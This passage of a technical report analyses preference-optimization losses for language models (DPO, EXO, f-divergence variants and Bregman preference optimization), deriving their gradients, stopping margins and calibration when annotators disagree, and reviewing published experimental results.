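where the expectation runs over all the ways in which the reference model might finish the response. To match π*, the policy has to anticipate the reward of text that it has not yet written.

For some rewards, matching the target policy is very hard. One example is a reward that is high when the response gives the two prime factors of a large number and zero otherwise. Checking an answer takes only one multiplication. But for a small enough β the target policy almost always answers correctly, so a model that matched it could factor large numbers, for which no efficient classical algorithm is known. Ji and colleagues make the same point informally, observing that a reward model, which judges finished text, is more flexible than a generator.

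A proof about the hardest cases is weak evidence about a reward learned from human judgments of summaries or chat replies. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) gives a condition under which the mismatch disappears. RLHF fits its reward model by maximum likelihood, just as DPO fits its policy. If the available reward functions are exactly the log ratios log(π/π_ref) of policies that the model can represent, and the best DPO policy is among those policies, then the model can reach the target defined by the fitted reward, and RLHF and DPO end at the same policy. A mismatch can occur only if the reward model can represent preferences that no available policy can match.

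It isn't obvious whether that happens in practice. Ji and colleagues started the policy and the reward model from the same pretrained network, but a reward model only has to score a finished response, so its rewards aren't limited to those the policy could match.

Finite data weaken the capacity argument further. In one experiment, Ji and colleagues trained a model with about six billion parameters on 83,000 preference pairs. A model that large may be able to fit nearly every label, in which case both losses can approach their minimum on the training data. The direction of the KL then affects which of the many fitting policies gradient descent finds, and the gradients on individual pairs probably matter more than the shape of the target. However, the experiments made only one pass over the data, with a learning rate of one millionth. Such short training keeps the policy near its starting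 point, which effectively limits its capacity, although Ji and colleagues report that both methods converged within that pass.

*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) identifies a different reason why DPO may not reach the target policy π*. It proves that when a certain condition fails, π* is not a minimum of the DPO loss, because starting from π* and widening the margin on a preference pair lowers the loss. The problem comes from the labels rather than the model's capacity. As the previous section showed, π* minimizes the expected loss when the labels follow the true Bradley–Terry probabilities, but with a single hard label, a wider margin always lowers the loss.

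### The EXO experiments

Ji and colleagues first tested the methods on a task with a known reward. GPT-2 large completed movie reviews from the IMDB dataset, and the log odds from a sentiment classifier served as the true, or "oracle", reward. They evaluated checkpoints on 512 review openings, with four completions of each, and plotted average reward against KL(π_θ‖π_ref). EXO earned a higher reward than DPO at the same KL, whether the methods learned from preference pairs or from a reward model.

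On this task, the forward-KL loss improved with four responses per prompt and got worse with eight. Ji and colleagues attribute the decline to the forward KL being mean-seeking, which fits Theorem 3.3, since more responses bring the loss closer to the true forward KL. The improvement is harder to interpret, because the switch from pairs to four responses also replaced hard labels with reward scores. Two settings of K are also weak evidence for a trend.

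The plot also favors the reverse KL because its axes are the two parts of J, and when the policy class is limited, minimizing the reverse KL to π* maximizes J within that class. The result supports EXO as a method for the reinforcement-learning objective. It doesn't show how many different good reviews each policy can write, and Ji and colleagues report no direct measure of diversity.

To compare the learned distributions, they drew 256 completions from the reference model for a few review openings and estimated how DPO, EXO and the optimal policy would reweight them. EXO closely followed the optimal policy on completions that were likely under the reference model, while DPO gave too much weight to unlikely ones. These estimates came from the runs trained on preference pairs.

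The other experiments used human preferences. Pythia-2.8B was trained to summarize Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset and to answer users in the helpfulness part of Anthropic's dialogue dataset. GPT-4 compared its outputs with those of the supervised reference model and with the preferred responses in the data. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each method won. PPO (proximal policy optimization) is a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Best-of-128 samples 128 responses from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest predicted reward.

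| Method | Trained or selected with | Summaries vs reference | Summaries vs winners | Dialogue vs reference | Dialogue vs winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Preference pairs | 57.0 | 30.5 | 58.0 | 37.0 |
| EXO | Preference pairs | 83.0 | 55.0 | 73.0 | 51.0 |
| Generalized DPO | Reward model | 70.0 | 41.0 | 75.5 | 49.0 |
| EXO | Reward model | 88.5 | 64.0 | 83.5 | 60.0 |
| PPO | Reward model | 77.0 | 52.0 | 66.5 | 52.0 |
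| Best-of-128 | Reward model | 83.5 | 60.0 | 86.0 | 63.0 |

EXO beat DPO in every column. GPT-4 judged one response to each of 100 prompts per policy, so every percentage has a standard error of about four or five points. The 26-point gap on summaries is far too large to be chance, but the 8-point gap on dialogue with a reward model could be.

It is much less certain that the direction of the KL caused these gaps, because the quality of the optimization evidently matters too. PPO optimizes the same reverse KL as EXO, yet in comparisons against the reference model it scored 11.5 points lower than EXO on summaries and 9 points lower on dialogue than the generalized DPO loss, which corresponds to the forward KL.

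The gap between EXO and DPO was also largest with preference pairs (K = 2), where the theorems offer the least support. In the binomial example, the two pairwise losses have the same minimum. The gradients suggest another possible explanation, which is that EXO benefited from having small gradients on confidently misordered pairs and from a finite target margin. Ji and colleagues did not test these possibilities separately.

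Tuning is another concern. They used the same hyperparameters for EXO and DPO, with an exponent β_π of 0.5 in these two tasks, and present this as a fair comparison. But they report tuning results for β_π and β_r only for EXO with a reward model. They tuned PPO separately, with ten trials in total on the human-preference datasets. DPO keeps raising margins that EXO would lower, so the same β may move the two policies different distances from the reference model, and the win rates don't control for that difference.

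In a tuning experiment on the dialogue task, Ji and colleagues held the product β = β_π·β_r at 0.05 and varied the split. The untempered split, the only one for which Theorem 3.2 gives the gradient of the original objective J, had the lowest win rates of the four, at 76.5% against the reference model and 52.0% against the winning responses. The best split, with β_π = 0.5, scored 83.5% and 60.0%. Most of these differences are within sampling error, but they give no evidence that matching J more exactly produced better responses.

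The last experiment trained ChatGLM2-6B to follow instructions, using the 83,000 human-labeled pairs to fit a reward model and another 49,000 prompts to train the policy. The test instructions covered multilingual tasks, creative writing, open-ended questions and role playing in equal numbers. EXO outperformed its closest competitor by 10% according to GPT-4 and by 5% according to human annotators. The human evaluation used 100 instructions, with three annotators per comparison.

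Ji and colleagues acknowledge that they tested no model larger than six billion parameters and that some runs still over-optimized the reward model. They also warn that a mode-seeking method depends more on an accurate reward model. If the reward model's highest peak is a mistake, a policy that concentrates on one peak may choose that one.

### Later use of the result

Apart from the f-PO experiments, which a later section covers, the 2025 and 2026 literature seems to contain no independent rerun of these comparisons and no direct rebuttal. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* comes closest to a rebuttal, since it limits when the capacity argument applies, but it doesn't dispute the theorems. Other papers mostly cite the result. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* says EXO reformulates DPO as distribution matching, which f-PO then extends.

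Some later accounts contain mistakes that would affect implementations of the method. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) repeats the claim that DPO uses the forward KL and calls it "the wrong direction". Its EXO loss for pairs swaps π_θ and π_ref. That loss equals −log σ(−m), so minimizing it would train the policy to prefer the losing response. *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence* (2025) uses EXO as a baseline, but the formula in its list of implementations omits ε and reverses the sign of the term σ(m)·log σ(m). If the code followed that formula, the baseline was not the method Ji and colleagues proposed.

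### Why papers disagree about DPO's label

DPO is a forward-KL method in Ji and colleagues' sense, which refers to the divergence between the target and the policy. Other papers use "forward" and "reverse" for different pairs of distributions. *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) distinguishes DPO "based on reverse KL-regularization" from a forward version, using the label for the penalty that ties the policy to the reference model. Standard DPO is a reverse-KL method in that sense because it comes from the penalty KL(π_θ‖π_ref).

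A third usage appears in work on flow models, which generate images by gradually transforming random noise. Han, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *FlowCPO*, classify FlowDPO, a version of DPO for these models, as "implicit reverse KL". Their classification starts from two distributions that the earlier sections did not use. They suppose that a response with reward r counts as preferred with probability σ(2ωr), where ω is a positive constant. Conditioning the reference model on a response being preferred gives π⁺, and conditioning it on being dispreferred gives π⁻. The log ratio of π⁺ to π⁻ is then 2ωr plus a constant for each prompt, so maximizing expected reward is equivalent to minimizing

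KL(π_θ‖π⁺) − KL(π_θ‖π⁻).

The label "reverse" means that the policy comes first in both terms. The policy's entropy cancels between them, and any penalty for leaving the reference model remains a separate term. FlowDPO receives the label because DPO's reward formula comes from KL-regularized reward maximization, a connection that Han, Liao and colleagues call "heuristic rather than formal". Their appendix bounds the DPO loss from above using FlowDPO's loss and a residual, but this doesn't establish that FlowDPO minimizes a reverse KL.

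| Description | Source | Distributions compared |
|---|---|---|
| DPO is forward KL | Ji and colleagues | Target first, policy second |
| DPO is reverse KL | The f-PO paper | The same, with the names swapped |
| DPO has reverse-KL regularization | *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* | Policy first, reference model second |
| FlowDPO is implicit reverse KL | Han, Liao and colleagues | Policy first, π⁺ and π⁻ second |

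Some methods for image models also use the reverse KL as their training objective. Han, Liao and colleagues count *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (2025) among them. Their own method, FlowCPO, uses the forward KL instead. It trains one branch of the model to match preferred images and a mirrored branch to match dispreferred ones, with regression losses that bound the two forward KLs under certain regularity conditions. Its targets differ from π* because the weight σ(2ωr) levels off at high rewards, while exp(r/β) keeps growing.

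In their main experiment, Han, Liao and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an image generator, on the best and worst of 16 images it had produced for each prompt. Averaged over five runs per method, FlowCPO scored 0.84 and FlowDPO 0.81 on GenEval, which tests whether an image contains the requested combination of objects. On a test of legible text in images, FlowCPO averaged 0.87 and FlowDPO 0.74. When the training images came from other generators, the results were mixed, and fine-tuning on preferred images alone did better on several reward measures.

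These scores don't show which direction of KL is better. The paper also classifies fine-tuning on preferred images alone as a forward-KL method, and in the main experiment it scored 0.74 on GenEval and 0.70 on text, below FlowDPO on both. FlowCPO, the other forward-KL method, scored above FlowDPO, which the paper labels reverse KL. Something other than direction, such as the way FlowCPO uses the dispreferred images, must therefore account for part of its lead.

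## What loss does each of the other divergences produce?

DPO and EXO come from the two directions of KL, and the other generators produce losses in the same way. Write s for σ(m), the probability that the policy assigns to the winner winning. The pairwise f-PO loss is then

(1 − ε)·f(s/(1 − ε)) + ε·f((1 − s)/ε),

with one term for the winner and one for the loser. Han and colleagues write out the DPO, EXO and alpha losses and leave readers to substitute the other generators. Simplifying the results makes it easier to see which preference pairs have the most influence on training. (Where the text names no source, the calculations are this report's own.)

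### The losses without label smoothing

As ε shrinks to zero, the winner's term becomes f(s). The loser's term is less obvious, because its argument u = (1 − s)/ε grows without limit. Since ε = (1 − s)/u, the term equals (1 − s)·f(u)/u, and its limit depends on how fast f grows. If f(u)/u approaches a constant c, the loss is

f(s) + c·(1 − s).

For the squared Hellinger distance, f(u)/u = (1 − 1/√u)², which approaches 1 as u → ∞. The loss is therefore (√s − 1)² + 1 − s, which simplifies to 2 − 2√s. The same steps give the other rows.

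| Divergence | Limit of f(u)/u | Loss as ε → 0 | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL (DPO) | 0 | −log s | None |
| Alpha, 0 < α < 1 | 1/α | (1 − s^(1−α)) / (α(1−α)) | 1/(α(1−α)) |
| Squared Hellinger | 1 | 2 − 2√s | 2 |
| Jensen–Shannon | log 2 | s·log s − (1 + s)·log(1 + s) + 2·log 2 | 2·log 2 ≈ 1.39 |
| Reverse KL (EXO) | Infinite | Infinite | None |
| Jeffreys | Infinite | Infinite | None |

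*Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* gives the unsmoothed f-PO loss as f(σ(m)) alone, omitting the losing response's term. This is correct for DPO but for no other row of the table. With the reverse KL, the remaining term is s·log s, which is smallest at s = 1/e ≈ 0.37, so a policy that minimized it would favor the losing response. The paper's f-PO runs used ε = 0.001, so the code may well have kept both terms.

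### Why EXO and Jeffreys need smoothing

For the reverse KL, f(u)/u is log u, and for the Jeffreys divergence it is (1 − 1/u)·log u. Both grow without limit, which is the problem of dividing by a zero label described earlier. The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids this problem by comparing each distribution with the average of the two, because the average is positive wherever either distribution is.

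The growth is slow. On an untrained pair, where s = ½, the EXO loss is 2.8 for ε = 0.001 and 6.2 for ε = 0.000001. Expanding the loss shows where the increase comes from:

(1 − s)·log(1/ε) + s·log(1/(1 − ε)) − H(s),

where H(s) = −s·log s − (1 − s)·log(1 − s) is the entropy of the policy's prediction. For very small ε the first term dominates, and dividing the loss by log(1/ε) leaves approximately 1 − s. Because Adam rescales its steps, it would then in effect be minimizing 1 − s.

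The Jeffreys loss has a compact form. With M = log((1 − ε)/ε), it is

(1 − ε − s)·(M − m),

the gap between the label and the prediction in probability, multiplied by the same gap in log odds. Rescaled in the same way, it also approaches 1 − s.

Reverse cross-entropy causes a similar problem in image classification. It is the EXO loss without the entropy term, so it contains log 0 when the label is certain. *Learning Sign Language Recognition under Label Noise* (2026) follows the usual practice of replacing log 0 with −4, which corresponds to ε ≈ 0.018. The paper combines reverse cross-entropy with ordinary cross-entropy in a weighted sum called symmetric cross-entropy, which resembles the Jeffreys divergence.

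### From DPO to EXO by changing α

With smoothing, the alpha loss simplifies to

[1 − (1 − ε)^α·s^(1−α) − ε^α·(1 − s)^(1−α)] / (α(1−α)).

The loss reduces to DPO's when ε = 0 and α approaches 1. Then s^(1−α) is approximately 1 + (1−α)·log s, and the loss becomes −log s.

The loss becomes the EXO loss in the limit α → 0 if ε stays positive. The winner's term (1 − ε)^α·s^(1−α) equals s·((1 − ε)/s)^α, which is approximately s − α·s·log(s/(1 − ε)) for small α. The same approximation applies to the loser's term, so the two terms sum to about 1 minus α times the EXO loss. Subtracting that sum from 1 and dividing by α gives the EXO loss. If ε were zero, the loss would instead grow like (1 − s)/α.

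When α is small, even a tiny ε matters. In their Pythia runs on preference pairs, Han and colleagues used α = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, which make ε^α about 0.50. Bringing ε^α below 0.01 would require an ε smaller than 10⁻²⁰. The unsmoothed formula therefore describes those runs poorly, and their loss was closer to EXO's.

Three of the four Llama and Mistral settings for α-PO use α = 0.99, and the fourth uses 0.925. At α = 0.99, the loss is nearly the same function of the margin as DPO's, so the name α-PO refers to a loss close to EXO in one set of experiments and a loss close to DPO in another.

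### The same losses in work on noisy labels

Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, proposed the loss (1 − p^q)/q, where p is the probability that a classifier gives to the labeled class. Setting p = s and q = 1 − α gives the unsmoothed α-PO loss multiplied by α. Han and colleagues don't mention this connection, but it follows from the two formulas. *Perspectives on Tsallis Statistics for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents the same loss as a cross-entropy based on Tsallis entropy, a generalization of Shannon entropy whose index corresponds to α.

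Zhang and Sabuncu wanted a compromise between cross-entropy and mean absolute error, which is proportional to 1 − p. Mean absolute error tolerates random mistakes in the labels. If a fraction η of labels are flipped, the expected loss on a pair is

(1 − η)·(1 − s) + η·s = η + (1 − 2η)·(1 − s).

When the flip rate η is below one half, the flips add a constant to the loss and scale down the rest, so the same policy still has the lowest loss. This holds because the losses for the two labels, 1 − s and s, add to a constant. Researchers call such losses symmetric. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) studies them for preference pairs and allows the two labels to have different flip rates, as long as both are below one half.

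But mean absolute error is hard to train with. On the CIFAR-100 image dataset with clean labels, Zhang and Sabuncu's network reached at most 38.3% test accuracy in 2,000 passes over the data when trained with mean absolute error. With cross-entropy, it reached 39.9% after seven passes.

*Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence Loss for Learning with Noisy Labels* (Englesson and Azizpour, 2021) uses another compromise. When its loss weights the label and the prediction equally, it is the Jensen–Shannon loss in the table divided by log 2. Changing the weights moves it toward cross-entropy or mean absolute error.

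Another theorem bounds the damage from random label flips for any bounded loss. Suppose one preference label in five is flipped and training finds the policy with the lowest loss on the resulting labels. Without smoothing, that policy's loss on clean labels exceeds the lowest possible value by at most 2% of the maximum loss for α = 0.1, 13% for Jensen–Shannon, 14% for α = 0.5 and 29% for α = 0.9. DPO's loss is unbounded, so the theorem does not cover it.

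The bound favors a small α, but the slow training with mean absolute error is a reason not to make α too small. *Perspectives on Tsallis Statistics for Artificial Intelligence* suggests learning the index during training. In its experiment, the index fell from 0.5 to about 0.31 at every noise level, including zero. For any fixed prediction, a lower index gives a lower loss, so gradient descent tends to lower the index even when every label is correct. It would be better to choose the index using held-out data with reliable labels.

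### Which pairs drive training

By the chain rule, the gradient of any of these losses on a pair is the gradient of m multiplied by a number, which acts as the pair's weight. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* proves a similar result for its own family of losses. The choice of loss changes each pair's weight but not the direction in which that pair alone would move the parameters. Over a batch, the weights do affect the direction of the total gradient.

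The next table gives the weight as −dL/dm, so a positive value means that gradient descent raises the margin. The rows for EXO, Jeffreys and α = 0.1 use ε = 0.001, and the others use no smoothing.

| Loss | Push on the margin | m = −4 | m = 0 | m = 4 | Push at −4 ÷ push at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 − s | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 1.96 |
| Alpha, α = 0.5 | 2√s·(1 − s) | 0.26 | 0.71 | 0.04 | 0.37 |
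| Squared Hellinger | √s·(1 − s) | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.37 |
| Jensen–Shannon | s(1 − s)·log((1 + s)/s) | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Alpha, α = 0.1 | 10·s(1 − s)·[((1 − ε)/s)^0.1 − (ε/(1 − s))^0.1] | 0.18 | 1.34 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| EXO | s(1 − s)·(M − m) | 0.19 | 1.73 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Jeffreys | s(1 − s)·(M − m) + 1 − ε − s | 1.17 | 2.23 | 0.07 | 0.53 |

Most of the other losses resemble EXO more than DPO, because they give a pair with a margin of −4 a much smaller push than an undecided one. Jeffreys is an exception. Its push is the sum of EXO's and a smoothed DPO's, and the DPO part keeps the total close to 1 however negative the margin becomes.

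For the unsmoothed alpha loss, the push is DPO's multiplied by s^(1−α)/α. This factor is nearly constant when the policy ranks a pair confidently and correctly, and it shrinks toward zero when the policy is confidently wrong. The push peaks at m = log(1 − α), which is −0.7 for α = 0.5 and −4.6 for α = 0.99. A misranked pair at m = −4 pushes e^(4α) times as hard as a correctly ranked pair at m = 4, which is about 55 times as hard under DPO (α = 1) and about seven times as hard with α = 0.5.

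Since the standard margin starts at zero, a pair reaches −4 only if training on other pairs has moved the policy against its label. The label may be wrong, or the pair may be a valid exception to a pattern in the data, such as a short correct answer in a dataset where longer answers usually win. A smaller push on such pairs limits the damage from a wrong label but makes a real exception harder to learn.

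In image experiments, the benefit of generalized cross-entropy over cross-entropy depended on the kind of label error. Englesson and Azizpour trained the same network on CIFAR-10 with several losses and averaged five runs of each. When 40% of the labels were randomly wrong, test accuracy was 87.7% with cross-entropy and 92.8% with generalized cross-entropy. With clean labels, both reached 95.8%. When 40% of the labels were wrong in ways that depended on the true class, both scored about 87%. Annotators who share a bias would make such systematic errors, so results with random errors may overstate the benefit for preference data.

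*FocalPO* (2025) also reduces the influence of misranked pairs, but it multiplies DPO's loss by s^γ, whereas α-PO in effect multiplies the gradient. The resulting loss, −s^γ·log s, decreases as s falls below e^(−1/γ), so minimizing it pushes the worst-ranked pairs further in the wrong direction. This happens below s = 0.37 when γ = 1, and only in extreme cases when γ is small. Other methods look for bad labels directly. PerpCorrect, described in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026), detects and corrects them using differences in perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a model.

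A convex loss can't have this smaller push on confident mistakes, because wherever it slopes downward, its slope can only stay the same or get steeper as the margin becomes more negative. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (2024) studies convex losses, including DPO, IPO (squared loss) and SLiC (hinge loss). Its framework therefore doesn't cover the bounded losses here, or EXO and Jeffreys with ε = 0.001.

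### Where the margin stops

Without smoothing, the DPO, alpha, Hellinger and Jensen–Shannon losses push the margin upward however large it already is. With ε above zero, each loss is an f-divergence between the prediction (s, 1 − s) and the label (1 − ε, ε), so it is zero only when s = 1 − ε. The corresponding margin is

m = M = log((1 − ε)/ε),

whichever generator is used. There is no other stopping point, because the general formula for the push is

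s(1 − s)·[f′((1 − s)/ε) − f′(s/(1 − ε))].

The derivative f′ increases with its argument, which makes the bracket positive below M and negative above it.

The stopping margin is 6.9 for ε = 0.001, 4.6 for ε = 0.01 and 2.2 for ε = 0.1. Because m contains the factor β, the same margin can correspond to very different changes in the policy. Han and colleagues multiplied the log ratios by 0.5 in their Pythia runs on preference pairs. A margin of 6.9 then means that the policy's odds of the winner against the loser are about a million times the reference model's. With β = 0.1, the value that *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* used for f-PO on dialogue, the factor is about 10³⁰. Modest changes in each token's probability can multiply to a factor of this size over responses hundreds of tokens long.

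Close to M, every loss is approximately

½·f″(1)·ε(1 − ε)·(m − M)².

The constant f″(1) is 1 for both KL directions and the alpha family, 2 for Jeffreys, and ½ for Hellinger and Jensen–Shannon. The divergences therefore differ only in scale near the stopping point. At ε = 0.001 the curve is so shallow that the pull toward M is weak, and a short training run may end well before a pair reaches M.

The smoothed forward-KL loss is, up to a constant, conservative DPO (cDPO), whose formula appears in *Would I Lie To You?* (2024). Its push is 1 − ε − s, and *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* describes ε as the noise rate. With ε = 0.1, the stopping margin falls to 2.2, but the push on a pair with a margin of −4 is still 0.88, compared with 0.98 for DPO. Smoothing mainly limits how far the policy moves on pairs it already ranks correctly,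 while lowering α mainly reduces the influence of pairs it ranks wrongly.

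## Is the trained policy still calibrated when annotators disagree?

If annotators always prefer the same response in a pair, every f-PO loss with label smoothing pushes the pair's margin toward log((1 − ε)/ε), whichever generator it uses. When annotators disagree, some labels push the margin up and others push it down, and the generator determines the margin at which they balance.

A policy has good preference calibration if σ(m), the win probability it implies for a response, equals p, the probability that annotators prefer that response. (A later section covers a different kind of calibration, whether a model's confidence in its own answers matches their accuracy.) Under the Bradley–Terry model, the target policy π* satisfies σ(m) = p on every pair, so a policy that exaggerates how often the better response wins has overshot its target. Annotators disagree often enough for this to matter.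 Korbak and colleagues cite a 68% agreement rate, which would mean p = 0.8 if every pair were equally contested.

### Where the margin settles

Suppose that a fraction p of annotators prefer the first of two responses and that each label simply records a winner. Let m be the first response's margin over the second, let s = σ(m), and let L(s) be the loss when the first response wins. The expected loss is

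p·L(s) + (1 − p)·L(1 − s).

An unrestricted model can choose m freely for each pair. L is convex in s for every generator, so there is only one minimum. (The calculations in this section are this report's own, except where the text names a source.)

For DPO, setting the derivative to zero gives p/s = (1 − p)/(1 − s). The solution is s = p, or equivalently m = log(p/(1 − p)), so the policy is calibrated.

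For α-PO, the expected loss is a constant minus a positive multiple of A·s^(1−α) + B·(1 − s)^(1−α), where

A = p(1 − ε)^α + (1 − p)ε^α and B = pε^α + (1 − p)(1 − ε)^α.

At the minimum, (s/(1 − s))^α = A/B, which means that m = (1/α)·log(A/B).

For EXO, the derivative with respect to s is m − (2p − 1)·log((1 − ε)/ε). The margin therefore settles at

m = (2p − 1)·log((1 − ε)/ε).

Like EXO, identity preference optimization (IPO), the squared-loss method mentioned earlier, makes the optimal margin proportional to 2p − 1, the majority's lead over the minority. Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Cal-DPO*, write IPO's loss as (m/β − 1/(2β))², and minimizing its average over the two possible labels gives m = (2p − 1)/2. With ε = 0.001, EXO's margin is 13.8 times as large.

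The Jensen–Shannon and Jeffreys optima have no simple formula, so the table gives numerical solutions. DPO uses no smoothing here, and the other losses use ε = 0.001.

| Loss | Margin at p = 0.7 | σ(m) | Margin at p = 0.9 | σ(m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.85 | 0.70 | 2.20 | 0.90 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 1.48 | 0.81 | 5.00 | 0.993 |
| Alpha, α = 0.5, and squared Hellinger | 1.58 | 0.83 | 3.90 | 0.98 |
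| Jeffreys | 1.68 | 0.84 | 3.38 | 0.97 |
| Alpha, α = 0.1 | 2.67 | 0.94 | 5.45 | 0.996 |
| EXO | 2.76 | 0.94 | 5.53 | 0.996 |

Only DPO trains a calibrated policy. When 30% of annotators disagree with the majority, a policy at EXO's optimum behaves as if only 6% did. Policies trained with any of the losses still rank the majority's choice first, so a test that checks only which response the policy ranks higher would not reveal the miscalibration.

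At p = 0.7, smoothing has little effect on the Jensen–Shannon optimum, which is 1.49 without it. Smoothing matters much more for α = 0.1, where the unsmoothed margin would be 8.47.

### Why averaging hard labels distorts the result

The distortion comes from averaging the losses for hard labels, which is not the same as computing the loss for the average label. The divergences do not cause it by themselves, since the version of f-PO that Han and colleagues derive for data with rewards has its minimum at σ(m) = p for every generator.

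The reason is how each loss depends on the label q, which is 1 or 0 without smoothing. DPO's loss is linear in q, so replacing many hard labels with their average, p, doesn't change the average loss. The alpha loss uses q^α, which averages to p over hard labels, whereas the correct soft label would contribute p^α. EXO depends on the label's log odds, which smoothing sets to plus or minus 6.9. These average to (2p − 1)·6.9, whereas the correct soft label's log odds are log(p/(1 − p)).

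For EXO, ε therefore affects calibration as well as preventing division by zero, but no single value calibrates every pair. Raising ε to about 0.11 would give σ(m) = 0.7 on a pair with p = 0.7, but only 0.84 on a pair with p = 0.9.

A model also needs enough labels to learn p before it can reach these optima. Most datasets have one label per pair, so a model can estimate p only by generalizing across similar pairs. If it memorizes the labels instead, DPO loses its calibration too.

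### The same β can mean a different target

Without smoothing, the α-PO optimum simplifies to m = (1/α)·log(p/(1 − p)). Under the Bradley–Terry model, log(p/(1 − p)) is the reward gap between the two responses. Since m is β times the difference in log ratios, that difference equals the reward gap divided by αβ. The optimal policy is therefore the target policy with β replaced by αβ.

In the three-response example with β = 1, α-PO with α = 0.5 therefore ends at the target for β = 0.5. The resulting policy's KL divergence from the reference model is 0.92, compared with 0.32 for the intended target, and its score on the original objective J is 0.85 instead of 1.03. Someone who ran both losses at β = 1 might attribute the higher reward to the alpha-divergence, although DPO could have reached it by halving β.

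With hard labels, EXO's optimum is not the target policy for any β. A policy's margin for response 3 over response 1 must equal its margin for 3 over 2 plus its margin for 2 over 1. Reward gaps add up in this way, but the margins that minimize EXO's loss on each pair separately do not. In the example, they are 3.19 for a reward gap of 1 and 5.26 for a gap of 2, which would have to be 6.38 for the margins to add up. With pairs from the reference model, unlimited hard labels and ε = 0.001, the policy that minimizes the loss over all pairs is roughly (0.004, 0.06, 0.93). Its KL divergence from the reference model is 1.32, and it scores 0.61 on J, below the untrained model's 0.70. With true rewards in place of hard labels, EXO would reach the intended target.

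Comparing divergences at equal β therefore also means comparing policies trained toward different distances from the reference model. Ji and colleagues' win rates on human preference pairs may partly reflect this difference, because at p = 0.7 EXO's optimal margin is more than three times DPO's. This is less of a concern for their movie-review plot of reward against KL divergence. The problem is also small in Han and colleagues' Llama and Mistral runs, where α was at least 0.925 and the implied change in β is at most about 8%.

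Short training runs may stop well before reaching any of these optima, so the table doesn't predict the margins of real models. But it shows that equal values of β are not a neutral starting point.

### Matching ratios instead of probabilities

An appendix to *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* makes a similar objection to f-PO. It notes that Han and colleagues' theorems assume unlimited samples and a true reward function, and that no proof covers the simplified loss for preference pairs. Its counterexample is the Jeffreys divergence, for which it derives the condition p = s^(1−s). This differs from the calibrated condition p = s unless p is 0 or 1.

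That equation is wrong in detail. It uses s^(1−s) as the probability of one label, but this and the matching expression for the opposite label, (1 − s)^s, don't sum to one. At p = 0.7 the equation gives s ≈ 0.49, while minimizing the same loss directly gives 0.62. Including the losing response's term, which the paper omits, with ε = 0.001 gives 0.84. None of these equals 0.7, so the paper is still right that the simplified f-PO loss does not generally have its minimum at the target policy.

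The paper's alternative, Bregman preference optimization (BPO), keeps a free choice of loss without moving the optimum. It compares two odds ratios. One is R = e^(−m), the odds that the policy gives against the observed winner. The other is R* = (1 − p)/p, the true odds against that response. For a strictly convex function h, the Bregman divergence between them is

h(R*) − h(R) − h′(R)·(R* − R),

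the gap at R* between h and its tangent line at R. It is zero only when R = R*.

R* is unknown, but the loss can do without it. Averaging over the data weights each ordering of a pair by its probability, and p·R* = 1 − p is the probability of the opposite ordering. The term that contains R* is therefore an average over pairs with winner and loser exchanged, for which R becomes 1/R. This leaves a loss that depends only on the policy, the reference model and the observed label:

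h′(R)·R − h(R) − h′(1/R).

The paper proves that this loss equals the Bregman divergence up to a constant. Hard labels do not prevent calibration here, because the derivative of the expected loss is a positive quantity times pR − (1 − p), which is zero only at σ(m) = p. DPO corresponds to h(R) = ½[R log R − (1 + R) log(1 + R)]. Other choices of h change how strongly each pair affects the policy but keep DPO's optimum.

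The paper's preferred version is scaled Basu's power divergence (SBA), which has an adjustable exponent λ. Its push on the margin is

¼·(e^(−(λ+1)m) + e^(λm)),

which equals DPO's push of ½ when m = 0. If λ is positive, the push grows as the policy becomes more confident in the right answer. Disagreement among annotators restrains this growth, because the opposite labels push back. But if a pair has only one label and the model can fit it, the loss falls without limit. Two older members of the family, KLIEP and LSIF, have the same weakness, so the guarantee depends on the model not being able to memorize individual labels.

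### What the BPO experiments found

The main comparison used Pythia-2.8B, trained on Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues with the same starting model, β, learning rate and batch size for every loss. GPT-4 judged the responses. The table shows the paper's results alongside the optimal margin at p = 0.7 from the calculation above. Higher entropy means more varied output.

| Loss | Optimal margin at p = 0.7 | Win rate vs preferred responses (%) | Win rate vs reference model (%) | Entropy |
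|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.85 | 48.5 | 71.5 | 2.80 |
| f-PO, Jensen–Shannon | 1.48 | 54.5 | 76.0 | 2.53 |
| f-PO, Jeffreys | 1.68 | 51.5 | 68.0 | 2.44 |
| f-PO, α = 0.1 | 2.67 | 52.0 | 75.5 | 2.30 |
| EXO | 2.76 | 49.5 | 70.5 | 2.32 |
| BPO, KLIEP | 0.85 | 48.5 | 71.5 | 2.90 |
| BPO, LSIF | 0.85 | 50.5 | 72.5 | 2.91 |
| BPO, unscaled Basu's power | 0.85 | 51.0 | 75.5 | 2.80 |
| BPO, SBA | 0.85 | 57.0 | 77.0 | 3.01 |

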